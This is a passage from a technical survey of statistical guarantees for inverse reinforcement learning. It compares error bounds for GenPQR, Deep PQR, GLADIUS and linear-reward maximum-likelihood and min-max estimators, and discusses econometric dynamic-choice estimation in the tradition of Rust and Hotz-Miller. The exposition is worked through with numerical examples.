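|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (100/N)^(1/3) | 100,000 | 8 times |
| 10 | 2 | (100/N)^(1/7) | 1 billion | 128 times |

The exponent depends only on the ratio d/β. A problem with ten-dimensional states and smoothness β = 10 would have the same rate as the first row, but few applications give a reason to assume that much smoothness.

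The proof treats λ as a fixed parameter and absorbs powers of log(1/α) into the constants. At low temperature log(1/α) is about Γ/λ, so those constants grow as λ falls. The proof therefore doesn't show that the error vanishes as λ goes to zero with N fixed, though the formula seems to imply it.

The estimator in the theorem is the exact maximum-likelihood network under a limit on the number of nonzero weights, and the right limit depends on β, K and τ_mix. Ordinary gradient training doesn't enforce such a limit and isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover networks trained this way.

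### The least-squares reward that a learner can compute

A learner that doesn't know P and the visit shares has to approximate the projection. Belomestny and colleagues approximate it with p basis functions of the state, such as polynomials or splines, and replace P with a version that acts only on combinations of these functions. This is a Galerkin approximation, a standard way to reduce an equation for a function to an equation for finitely many coefficients.

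The resulting linear equations contain averages over the expert's visits and products and inverses of such averages. A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of each average but not of the products. The algorithm therefore keeps fast variables, which track the intermediate averages, and slow variables, which move in smaller steps and track the coefficients of V. It uses a second expert trajectory, independent of the one used to estimate the policy and equally long. It uses π̂ to average each basis function over the expert's action choices.

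Let E_N be the first-stage error, meaning the square root of the bound on K(π̂). Theorem 5.8 bounds the distance to the least-squares reward, up to constants, by the sum of these terms:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Estimated policy, as in the ideal case | λ√L · E_N |
| Finite number of basis functions | λ log(1/α) · p^(−β/d) / (1−γ) |
| Averaging over π̂ instead of π | C_p · λ log(1/α) · (E_N + E_N²) / (1−γ)⁴ |
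| Stochastic updates | C′_p · log³(4/δ) / √N |

In the second row, β is the smoothness of the transition density. The first two rows are fairly mild. The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from the earlier bound on the change in the projection.

The constant C_p in the third row is B¹⁶ divided by the product of the fourth powers of two eigenvalues. B is the greatest length of the vector of basis functions at any state, and the eigenvalues measure how close those functions are to being redundant on the expert's data. Changing the basis can't make C_p small, because with p basis functions B² is at least p times the first eigenvalue and at least p|A| times the second, so C_p is at least p⁸|A|⁴. For 10 basis functions, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of E_N is at least 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Even if λ log(1/α) = 1 and E_N = 1/√N, pushing this term below 0.1 would take about 7 × 10³⁰ demonstrations.

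Adding basis functions makes the second row smaller and the third larger. When the smoothness equals the dimension, even the best number of basis functions gives an error bound that falls no faster than N^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as much data. The algorithm probably converges faster than this, because the proof multiplies worst-case norms of several matrices and their inverses. But Theorem 5.8 establishes convergence without giving a usable sample size.

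With finitely many states, a learner can avoid the basis functions by computing an estimate P̂ of P from counts and solving the least-squares problem directly. The earlier projection bound, γκ/(1−γ), then limits the effect of the error in P̂. The learner must also account for errors in the visit shares that define the norm.

### GenPQR

Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward, or GenPQR, recovers rewards normalized by a reference policy. It is the method proposed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, and it reduces the second stage to policy evaluation, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. After estimating the policy, the learner finds the function Q that solves

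Q(s,a) = λ log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ · E[ Q(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and ν picks a′. It then reports

r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The corresponding V is the negative of the ν-average of Q. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and the second action as a zero-reward anchor, log π is −0.31 for the first action and −1.31 for the second. Solving the equation gives Q-values of −12.13 and −13.13, and subtracting the anchor's Q-value from both recovers the rewards (1, 0).

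Fitted Q-evaluation is one way to solve for Q. The learner starts with Q = 0. In each round it computes the right-hand side of the equation for every observed transition, using the previous Q and the next state that actually occurred, and regresses the results on (s,a). The regression averages out the randomness in the next state, so the learner doesn't need a model of P. Each round multiplies the influence of the starting guess by γ, so that influence falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

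Theorem 3 separates the two sources of error. In the norm weighted by the data,

‖r̂ − r*‖ ≤ √C₁ · { ‖Q̂ − Q‖ + (1 + γ√C/(1−γ)) · λ‖log π̂ − log π‖ },

where r* is now the true normalized reward and Q is the exact solution for the estimated policy. The first term is the error from policy evaluation and the second the error from classification. C₁ is the largest ratio ν(a|s)/π(a|s), which for an anchor action is one over its smallest probability. C multiplies C₁ by two further coverage ratios. One compares the states that ν would visit in the long run with the states in the data, and the other compares the next states in the data with those that ν would visit.

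These ratios can be large even when the anchor action is common. Suppose the anchor action is to leave a machine alone. Following ν forever leads to states with many broken machines, and an expert who repairs machines promptly provides little data about those states.

The policy-error factor grows with the horizon because V accumulates errors along the path that ν would follow. At γ = 0.9, the choice of representative changes the factor considerably:

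| Representative | Factor multiplying the log-policy error |
|---|---|
| Least squares, with P and visit shares known | λ |
| Average reward under the expert's own policy fixed | 10λ |
| Anchor action with probability 0.1 | 93λ |

The last two rows assume that the two further coverage ratios equal 1. These are upper limits, and errors often cancel. For example, if actions don't affect the next state, the accumulated part is the same for every action and cancels, leaving a factor of at most 3.2λ for the anchor.

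Theorem 4 adds the details of fitted Q-evaluation. If the true and estimated policies both give every action at least probability p₀, the error is, up to logarithms, of order

√(C₁C)/(1−γ) · ( ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p₀n)) )

for n transitions and λ = 1. The numbers d_F and d_U measure the complexity of the models for Q and for the policy. The inherent Bellman error ε_F is the worst error the regression model makes when it tries to represent one update of any function it contains. More data don't reduce it.

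The factor 1/√p₀ comes from converting the divergence into a squared log-error, and it is far larger than it needs to be. At a floor of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, that step multiplies the error by 420. Belomestny and colleagues prove an inequality for the same two quantities with the factor √(log(1/α) + 2), which is 3.7 at this floor. GenPQR's analysis could use the same inequality, and this step would then enlarge the error much less when the expert is nearly deterministic. The ratio C₁ would still be large if the anchor action is rare.

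However, the displayed rate understates the dependence on the horizon because it treats the size of the Q-values as a constant. Their size can be of order log(1/p₀)/(1−γ), as the value of −13 in the one-state example suggests. Regression error typically scales with the size of the targets, so the regression term can gain a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

### Deep PQR

GenPQR extends Deep PQR, which Geng, Nassif and colleagues published in 2020 for anchor actions. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Deep PQR also begins by estimating the policy. It then learns the anchor action's Q-value using only transitions where the expert took that action, and calculates the other actions' Q-values from log-ratios of the estimated probabilities. A final regression removes the expected future value, leaving the reward.

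GenPQR drops the final regression and fits Q to transitions from all actions together. If the expert takes the anchor in 1% of 100,000 transitions, Deep PQR's anchor step has 1,000 observations, while GenPQR's regression uses all 100,000. GenPQR's advantage comes from models that can use data on one action to estimate Q for others. If both methods instead store a separate number for each state and action, they solve the same equations with the same counts and return the same reward. GenPQR's bound also contains √C₁, which is at least 10 in this example and so offsets the tenfold gain in accuracy that 100 times as many observations would bring.

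Deep PQR's finite-sample theorem applies to a specific neural-network architecture and requires the policy error to be small at every state and action. GenPQR's theorem requires this error to be small only on average over the data, the kind of guarantee classification theory provides. It also covers continuous actions and cases where no single action is a natural anchor.

### Fitting the policy and Q together

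Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) replace the two stages with a single objective, which Kang restates in the lecture note. The learner fits Q directly and uses the softmax of Q/λ as the policy. The first part of the objective, the likelihood of the observed actions, determines the differences between Q-values in the same state. The second part penalizes violations of the soft Bellman equation at an anchor action with a known reward, which fixes the level of Q in each state.

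The Bellman part of the objective needs a correction because the data contain only one next state per transition. Squaring the difference between Q(s,a) and r(s,a) + γV(s′) adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the squared Bellman error. If V(s′) is 0 or 10 with equal probability and γ = 0.9, even the true Q has an average penalty of 20.25. Minimizing the uncorrected objective would favor a Q that makes future values artificially similar. The GLADIUS algorithm therefore trains a second function ζ(s,a) to predict V(s′) and subtracts γ² times its squared prediction error. It alternates gradient steps on ζ and Q, then returns r̂ = Q − γζ. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the correction is unnecessary.

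Theorem 6.8 in Kang accounts for both optimization and sampling error. After T gradient steps on N transitions with suitable step sizes, the typical error in Q, weighted by the expert's visits, is of order 1/√N + T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the sampling term falls to 0.01 with 10,000 transitions, but the optimization term takes 100 million steps to do so.

Unlike the others, this guarantee bounds the expected squared error of Q, but the reported reward also depends on how well ζ predicts future values. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true Q and that a small objective value implies a small error in Q.

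The theorem also restricts how the model's outputs respond to its parameters. In a linear model, the feature vectors at all the state-action pairs where the objective evaluates Q must be linearly independent. The likelihood evaluates every action in each observed state, so 10,000 distinct states with four actions require at least 40,000 parameters. With continuous states, this number grows with the data, and the constants in the bound may grow too. The theorem doesn't make that dependence explicit, so the bound may shrink more slowly than 1/√N in such settings. For neural networks, Kang verifies the condition only for very wide ones whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

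### Assumptions about the floor, the data and the models

| | Least-squares reward, ideal version | GenPQR with fitted Q-evaluation | Empirical-risk method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability floor | Every policy in the learner's class | True and estimated policies | Follows from bounded rewards |
| Data | One long run that mixes from any start | Transitions from a fixed distribution, with enough coverage of ν | Independent transitions from the expert's discounted visits |
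| Models | Bounded covering numbers; a misfit adds to the error | Policy model accurate on average; Q model nearly closed under Bellman updates | Contains the true Q; outputs respond independently to parameters |
| Outside knowledge | P and the visit shares | ν and g | Rewards of an anchor action |
| Guarantee | High probability, on the reward | High probability, on the reward | In expectation, on Q |

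If the floor might exclude the expert, the learner can lower it as data accumulate. For the least-squares reward, this increases the bound only through logarithms of 1/α.

Mixing is harder to arrange because it depends on the expert and the environment. Suppose two states are equally good, and the expert does best by staying in either one but leaves once in 1,000 steps. By the definition above, the mixing time is about 690 steps, so a run of 100,000 pairs contains only about 145 mixing times. Lowering the expert's temperature lowers the probability of leaving and lengthens the mixing time at the same rate. Several shorter runs started in different states would cover both states, but departures would still be rare. GenPQR's typical rates assume independent transitions, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that similar results for trajectory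 data again need mixing conditions.

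## Finite-sample bounds for rewards that are linear in known features

A learner that assumes a linear reward, r_t(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ_t(s,a)⟩ at step t, only estimates the weights θ of the d known features φ. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 features, it estimates 5 weights instead of 30 independent action probabilities. It can also search over rewards directly, without estimating the policy first.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the squared error of such a search falls as 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. They assume that the process lasts T steps without discounting and that the learner knows the dynamics. Let Φ(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory τ, F̂ the average of Φ over the demonstrations, π_θ the soft-optimal policy for weights θ, and J(θ) the expected reward plus entropy bonus that π_θ earns.

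### Maximum likelihood and min-max

Maximum likelihood chooses θ to minimize the average of −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) over the demonstrations. The min-max form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead chooses θ to make the demonstrations least suboptimal. For each θ, the best policy has value J(θ), and the demonstrations have average value ⟨θ, F̂⟩, up to an entropy term that doesn't depend on θ, so this method minimizes J(θ) − ⟨θ, F̂⟩. The gradient of J is the expected feature total under π_θ, so at an interior minimum the recovered policy's expected feature total equals the demonstrations' average.

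The two objectives are closely related. The softmax formula gives −λ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − rₜ(sₜ,aₜ) − PVₜ₊₁(sₜ,aₜ). Summing over a trajectory makes most of the values cancel, which leaves

−λ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) = J(θ) − ⟨θ, Φ(τ)⟩ + Σₜ δₜ, with δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − PVₜ₊₁(sₜ,aₜ).

The residual δₜ is positive when the next state is better than the agent could expect. The sum starts with δ₀ = V₁(s₁) − J(θ), which makes the same comparison for the initial state. Under the true dynamics, each residual has mean zero, so the two objectives agree in expectation up to the factor λ. If the dynamics are deterministic, every residual is zero, so the objectives also agree on any finite data set. This is the first part of Theorem 3.1 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

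The second part concerns a learner that fits a policy class directly, as in behavior cloning. This is equivalent to solving the min-max problem over rewards of the form λ log p, where p is a policy in the class, even when transitions are random. These rewards have V = 0 in every state, so the value doesn't depend on which state a random transition reaches.

For other rewards, the average luck in a finite sample is usually not zero, and it depends on θ through V. The min-max loss is always convex in θ, but adding this term can make the likelihood nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and λ = 1. The agent starts in state x, where action a leads to state y and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a pays θ_x in x or θ_y in y, and b pays nothing. The only demonstration takes b, lands in y and takes a, so the residual is half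 of V(y) − V(x). The losses at two points and their midpoint are:

| (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The likelihood loss here is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it is not convex. A learner that follows the gradient of the likelihood could therefore get stuck at a poor solution.

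Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) show in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that maximum likelihood with linear rewards is the Lagrangian dual of maximizing entropy subject to matching the expert's features, and conclude that the likelihood problem is concave (convex when written as a loss). The example doesn't contradict them, because their likelihood is an expectation over the expert's trajectories, and the residuals vanish in that expectation.

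### The 1/n rate

Let θ⋆ minimize the expected min-max loss among weights of length at most B, and let θ̂ minimize the loss on the data. If the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in this set, θ⋆ is the true θ. Let M be the Hessian of J at θ⋆, the matrix of second derivatives, and let h be its smallest eigenvalue, which Theorem 4.4 assumes is positive. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants,

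‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖²_M ≲ d⋆ log(1/δ)/n + R² log²(1/δ)/(hn²),

where ‖x‖²_M = xᵀMx and R bounds the length of the feature total over the steps that remain at any time.

The theorem also bounds the trajectory-level Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence between the expert's and the recovered policy's action probabilities, summed over the steps of a trajectory and averaged over expert trajectories. This divergence exceeds its minimum over all allowed θ by at most 1/λ times the same bound.

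The effective dimension d⋆ is the trace of ΣM⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some allowed θ, then d⋆ = λd, and the leading term of the divergence bound is of order d/n at any temperature and horizon. For large n, the average divergence is d/(2n), which is 0.01 with 10 features and 500 trajectories. A later section covers the matching lower bound, Theorem 4.5 of the same paper.

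The theorem still holds when no reward in the class explains the expert, but θ̂ then quickly approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not reflect the expert's preferences. Suppose there is one decision between two actions at λ = 1, with one feature that marks the first action. The expert always takes the first action, and the learner allows weights up to 5. Both θ⋆ and θ̂ then equal 5 for any number of demonstrations, so the estimation error is zero. The divergence is still 0.0067 because the fitted policy sometimes takes the other action. The weight of 5 comes from the learner's limit and does not measure how much the expert prefers the first action.

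### Errors that change behavior

The Hessian has an explicit form:

M = (1/λ) E Σₜ AₜAₜᵀ.

The vector Aₜ contains the feature advantages. A feature's advantage is how much more of that feature the agent collects in expectation by taking aₜ than by sampling an action from π_θ⋆. An error Δ in the weights has squared norm (1/λ) E Σₜ ⟨Δ, Aₜ⟩², where the expectation is over trajectories of π_θ⋆. This is large only if the reward ⟨Δ, φ⟩ favors some actions over others in states the policy visits.

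If ⟨Δ, φ⟩ is potential shaping, it does not favor any action, so Δ has norm zero. Conversely, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an error of norm zero never changes the distribution of trajectories. The zero-norm directions are the same at every θ, so they depend on the features and the environment but not on the expert's reward. If any exist, the learner can project them out and apply the theorem to the remaining directions, with h as the smallest positive eigenvalue.

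For small errors, the trajectory-level divergence is about ‖Δ‖²_M/(2λ). In the earlier two-action example, M is p(1−p)/λ, where p is the probability of the better action. At λ = 1, this is the same weighting as in the expert-weighted norm.

A small Hessian norm doesn't guarantee accurate weights. Suppose a driver makes two choices on every trip at λ = 1. The first is between a paved road and a dirt road, with weight 1 on the paved one. The second is between routes of 1.00 and 0.99 km, with weight −1 per kilometer. After 10,000 trips, the errors are:

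| | Paved road | Kilometers |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | −1 |
| Curvature (diagonal entry of M) | 0.197 | 0.000025 |
| Standard error of the weight | 0.023 | 2.0 |
| The same error in the Hessian norm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two routes differ by 10 meters, so the driver picks the shorter one 50.25% of the time. The learner gets the sign of the length weight wrong about 31% of the time, but the average divergence from the driver's behavior is only 0.0001 because even a badly wrong weight predicts nearly the same choices. If both routes were equally long, the length feature would add the same constant to the reward for either route, so it would be pure shaping and the likelihood would have zero curvature in the length weight.

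### Why curvature gives 1/n instead of n^(−1/2)

The min-max loss depends on the data only through ⟨θ, F̂⟩. If e is the sampling error in F̂, the loss on the data equals the expected loss minus ⟨θ, e⟩. Since the loss on the data is no higher at θ̂ than at θ⋆, the expected loss at θ̂ exceeds that at θ⋆ by at most ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, e⟩.

The sampling error e is of order n^(−1/2), so bounding the length of θ̂ − θ⋆ by the constant 2B gives a bound on the excess loss of order n^(−1/2). This matches the rate of the earlier results that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite. To reach 1/n, they show that θ̂ − θ⋆ also shrinks like n^(−1/2). This would follow immediately if the curvature were M everywhere, because sampling error only adds a linear term to the loss, which would then move an interior minimum by exactly M⁻¹e.

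But the curvature of the loss changes with θ. In the two-action example it is proportional to p(1−p), which approaches zero as the gap grows, so a noisy estimate could in principle end up far away, where the loss is almost flat. Pseudo-self-concordance limits how quickly the curvature can fall. If C bounds the length of the summed feature advantages along any trajectory, for every θ, then moving the weights by a distance x changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(Cx/λ).

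Let Z be the summed advantage in some direction of unit length. The second derivative of J in that direction is E[Z²]/λ and the third is E[Z³]/λ². Since |Z| is at most C, the third derivative is at most C/λ times the second, so the curvature changes by at most a factor of e over a distance of λ/C.

With enough data, the tilt is too small to move the minimum outside this region, so the error ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_M is at most about 1.6‖e‖_{M⁻¹}. The bound on the excess loss is then a product of two factors of order √(d⋆/n), which makes it of order d⋆/n.

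Ignoring constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes 100 trajectories at the 1/n rate and 10,000 at the n^(−1/2) rate. The 1/n rate also gives a tighter bound on the error in the weights, guaranteeing a Hessian-norm error of order n^(−1/2), while an excess loss of n^(−1/2) only guarantees an error of order n^(−1/4).

### How much data is enough

The theorem doesn't assume that the expert visits every state with some minimum frequency, as the same authors' 2024 result for reward weights did. Rare events matter anyway because they can make h small, and n has to be at least of order

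(C log(1/δ)/(λh)) · max(Cd⋆/λ, R).

C can be 2R for deterministic dynamics and 2TR in general. For the two-action example at λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a threshold of 74/(p(1−p)) demonstrations, which is about 380 for a gap of 1, 11,000 for a gap of 5 and 1.6 million for a gap of 10. This is roughly three quarters of the visits needed for a standard error of 0.1, so in this example the theorem only applies once there are enough demonstrations to estimate the gap quite well. A global version of the theorem has no threshold, but its bound on the squared error is larger by a factor of up to (1 + 2BC/λ)².

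Unlike the Hessian norm, the threshold also depends on the units of the features. In the driving example, the threshold is about 5.9 million trips. If the learner gives the longer route a feature of 1 and the shorter one 0, the weight becomes −0.01 and every policy stays the same, but the threshold drops to about 1,500 trips. The estimate also stays the same as long as the length limit B doesn't bind, so the guarantee then applies to the 10,000 trips in the table. Rescaling doesn't help with rare actions, because it changes C² and h in the same proportion.

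### The effect of random transitions

When transitions are random, chance adds variance to the feature totals, and d⋆ can be much larger than λd. Suppose an agent chooses between action a, which wins a prize with probability 0.6, and action b, which wins it with probability 0.5. The only feature marks the prize, its weight is 1 and λ = 1, so the agent takes a 52.5% of the time. The min-max learner matches the frequency of prizes without using the actions, while the likelihood learner uses the actions, which depend much more directly on the weight. In this example, d⋆ is 99 and λd is 1. To estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.5, maximum likelihood requires about 1,600 demonstrations and min-max about 159,000.

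In this example, the learner can avoid the loss by crediting each action in advance with its chance of a prize, which is 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b. This is potential shaping and doesn't affect the likelihood, but it removes the randomness of the prizes from the min-max loss and lowers d⋆ to 1. Two descriptions of the same reward class can therefore give min-max estimates of very different accuracy.

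Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyze the maximum-likelihood estimator. If the expert fits the model, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the recovered trajectory distributions is of order d/n up to logarithms, for every n and under any dynamics. The squared distance never exceeds the divergence. If the expert doesn't fit the model, the bound includes the largest log-ratio between the expert's trajectory probabilities and those of the policy for θ⋆, and this log-ratio can be infinite.

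The likelihood bound assumes that the learner finds the global minimum of a loss that may not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore leave open whether any tractable algorithm is statistically optimal under random transitions. Classical theory partly answers this question for large samples, where a single Newton step on the likelihood from the min-max estimate is enough to match the accuracy of maximum likelihood. Proving a finite-sample guarantee for such a method would still require bounding how much the curvature of the likelihood varies with the data.

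### Environment samples and optimization steps

Theorem 4.4 is stated in terms of the number of expert trajectories and assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and minimizes the loss exactly. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, state their results in terms of the number of environment samples, and Zeng and colleagues use the number of updates.

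| Result | What it counts | Goal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Expert trajectories | Excess divergence of at most ε | 1/ε |
| Renard and colleagues | Environment samples | A reward under which the expert is ε-optimal | 1/ε² |
| Renard and colleagues | Environment samples | A policy within ε of the expert's in every state | 1/ε⁴ |
| Zeng and colleagues | Policy and reward updates | An ε-approximate stationary point | 1/ε² |

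Renard and colleagues study discounted problems with a generative model. In each round, their algorithm simulates trajectories of random length to estimate the Q-values of the current policy, replaces the policy with the softmax of those estimates, and takes one gradient step on the reward weights. After K rounds, the expert's expected loss under the averaged reward exceeds the loss under the best reward in the class by at most an error of order 1/√K plus a term for cutting the demonstrations short. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. They give the expected sample count as 2BK/(1−γ) for batches of B trajectories. Since every round estimates Q for all state-action pairs, the count should also grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

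The theorem contains no term for the number N of demonstrations. Its proof replaces the demonstrated feature average with the expert's true one, apart from the truncation error. This step is invalid because the algorithm fits the recovered weights to those same demonstrations; it would be valid if the weights were independent of them. Suppose γ is close to 0, λ = 1, and an expert who chooses between two actions with equal probability provides one demonstration. With one feature per action, the learner recovers a reward gap of 1, the largest its constraint allows, and the expert's loss stays near 0.12 however many environment samples the learner draws. The full bound needs an additional term of order 1/√N. In the finite-horizon setting of Theorem 4.4, the corresponding term decreases as 1/n.

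The exponent doubles from 2 to 4 because the expert's loss is quadratic in the policy error. If the expert spends at least a share ϑ of its discounted time in every state, the loss is at least 2λϑ/(1−γ) times the square of the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. For λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ϑ = 0.01, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires a loss of at most 0.002, which takes about 2,500 times as many samples as a loss of 0.1. Unlike Theorem 4.4, this result requires the expert to visit every state. Both results hold in expectation, and Renard and colleagues note that they have no high-probability version.

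Zeng and colleagues' algorithm also alternates between one policy update and one reward update. It allows nonlinear rewards, for which a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) may be far from the best fit, but with linear rewards, any stationary point of the expected likelihood is a global optimum. Renard and colleagues object that the method needs exact Q-values and infinitely long trajectories, and that its guarantee doesn't bound the expert's loss under the recovered reward.

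The reward update compares the features of a demonstrated trajectory with those of a simulated one. If the learner draws the demonstrations from a fixed data set, the average update follows the gradient of the min-max loss, even though the update was derived from the likelihood. Under random transitions, the algorithm therefore avoids the nonconvexity of the sample likelihood, but its estimates are as sensitive to chance variation in the demonstrations as any min-max estimate.

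Benefiting from the 1/n rate also takes more computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that K rounds of suitable alternating updates bring the min-max loss to within order 1/√K of its minimum. To make this gap no larger than the statistical error λd/n, K must be of order (n/(λd))². With 10 features and λ = 1, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rounds for 1,000 demonstrations and a million rounds for 10,000 demonstrations.

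## Large-sample inference and confidence intervals

The finite-sample bounds hold at a stated number of demonstrations, but their constants are often too large for a learner to judge how accurate a particular estimate is. Econometricians usually study how an estimator is distributed as the sample size n grows. If the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n contains the true value in about 95% of data sets when n is large. The learner can estimate σ from the data, so the width of the interval reflects the problem at hand rather than a worst case. But the theory doesn't specify how large n has to be before the normal approximation is good.

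### Estimation with and without solving the decision problem

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which engines to replace. Operating costs rise with mileage, while a replacement costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the parameters θ of the costs as Zurcher perceived them, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down.

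Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm has two loops. For each candidate θ, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations to find the replacement probabilities that θ implies. The outer loop then adjusts θ to make the observed decisions more likely. Kang describes the method as statistically efficient but computationally demanding, because the inner loop has to run again for every θ. Rust's preferred monthly discount factor was 0.9999, at which plain value iteration takes about 46,000 rounds to shrink the error of a starting guess to 1% of its initial size.

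Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoid the inner loop. They prove that choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions, for Gumbel shocks and many other shock distributions. In the Gumbel case, the softmax formula gives V(s) = Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) for every action a. So if the model gives the Q-value of one action in a state, we can estimate V there from the observed frequency of that action.

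Hotz and Miller's main example is a couple deciding each year whether to be sterilized. Sterilization is irreversible, so its Q-value is the discounted utility of the children the couple already has, which is an explicit function of θ. Suppose 8% of couples in some state choose it. Since −log 0.08 is about 2.5, having a free choice in that state is worth 2.5λ more than having to be sterilized at once. The value of waiting a year is the average of such terms over next year's possible states. The learner can therefore compute the Q-values for any θ by plugging in estimated probabilities. Hotz and Miller prove that the resulting estimate of θ has an error of order 1/√N and is approximately normal in large samples.

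If no action ends the decision problem, the learner must sum terms over many future steps. Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, use the same inversion in an estimator based on simulated paths. In the version Kang describes, the simulated agent always takes the anchor action, and the learner sums −λ log π̂ along the path. The paths must be on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps long, so errors in the estimated dynamics accumulate.

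With many or continuous states, the learner also has to estimate the choice probabilities with a smoothing or machine-learning method, whose error usually falls more slowly than 1/√N and carries over to θ. *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (2016) corrects the estimating equations so that small errors in the choice probabilities have no first-order effect on θ. *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (2018) extends this approach to models in which even unlimited data would only narrow θ down to a set. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) combines a similar correction with value estimates learned directly from observed transitions. These methods still describe the reward with finitely many parameters. If the true reward doesn't fit that description, a narrow interval for θ can still lead to wrong predictions.

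### Policy values under the pseudo-reward

Van der Laan and colleagues do not assume a parametric form for the reward. They use λ log π as a pseudo-reward, which gives the correct differences in value between policies. Each policy's value under this pseudo-reward is lower than its true value by the expert's average soft value at the starting state.

In the example with one state, two actions, a reward gap of 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

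| Policy | True rewards (1, 0) | Pseudo-reward log π |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10 | −3.13 |
| The expert's policy | 7.31 | −5.82 |
| Always the second action | 0 | −13.13 |

Each entry in the last column is 13.13 lower than the one beside it. A learner who knows only π can't work out this difference, but can tell that always taking the first action earns 2.69 more than the expert does.

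These values count rewards but not the entropy bonus, so a policy can score higher than the expert's, which is optimal only for the sum of the two. With the bonus included, the expert's total is 13.13 and the first action's total is still 10.

### Why an average is easier to estimate than a function

A learner usually estimates log π with an error that falls more slowly than 1/√n, because it has to learn a whole function. A policy's value is a single number, and the learner can correct its estimate of that number for most of the error in its estimate of log π.

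Let π′ be the policy that the learner wants to evaluate, and set λ = 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Split the trajectories into parts. Fit all the functions below on some parts, average over the remaining part, and rotate. This procedure, cross-fitting, keeps the fitted functions independent of the data that correct them.
2. Estimate log π̂ by classification, and estimate the Q-function of π′ with log π̂ as its reward, for example by fitted Q-evaluation. Averaging Q̂ over the actions of π′ gives V̂.
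3. Estimate the occupancy ratio w(s), which is the expected discounted number of visits to s under π′ divided by the share of the data that comes from s.
4. Average V̂ over the observed starting states. This is the plug-in estimate.
5. Add the average, over all observed transitions, of the two corrections

w(s)·[π′(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1] and

w(s)·π′(a|s)/π̂(a|s)·[log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a)].

The first correction is needed because the reward itself is an estimate. The second removes errors in Q̂. Off-policy evaluation (estimating the value of one policy using data from another) uses the same second correction when rewards are observed.

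Suppose there is one state, γ = 0, and π′ always takes an action that the expert takes with probability 0.10. A smoothed classifier estimates this probability as 0.12. The plug-in value is log 0.12, or −2.12, while the true value is log 0.10, or −2.30, so the error is 0.18. In fresh data, the action makes up about 10% of choices, so the first correction averages 0.10/0.12 − 1, or −0.17. Adding it to the plug-in value leaves an error of 0.016, about half the square of the original error.

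The same cancellation occurs in general. To first order, the correction averages to minus the error in log π̂ under π′, so only a squared error remains. The second correction leaves products of two errors, one of which is Q̂'s error in the Bellman equation. With 10,000 trajectories and an error of 0.1 in the log-probabilities, the plug-in estimate can be off by 0.1. The correction reduces this to about 0.005, which is smaller than 1/√n = 0.01.

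If π̂ is a table of action frequencies and the learner averages over the same data, the first correction is exactly zero, so it doesn't help a learner with a few well-visited states. The correction matters when the learner smooths or regularizes its estimates, as it must with continuous states.

### Influence functions and efficiency

An influence function χ assigns a number to each trajectory. In large samples, trajectory i moves the estimate by χ(Oᵢ)/n, so that

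ψ̂ − ψ = (1/n) Σᵢ χ(Oᵢ) + a remainder much smaller than 1/√n,

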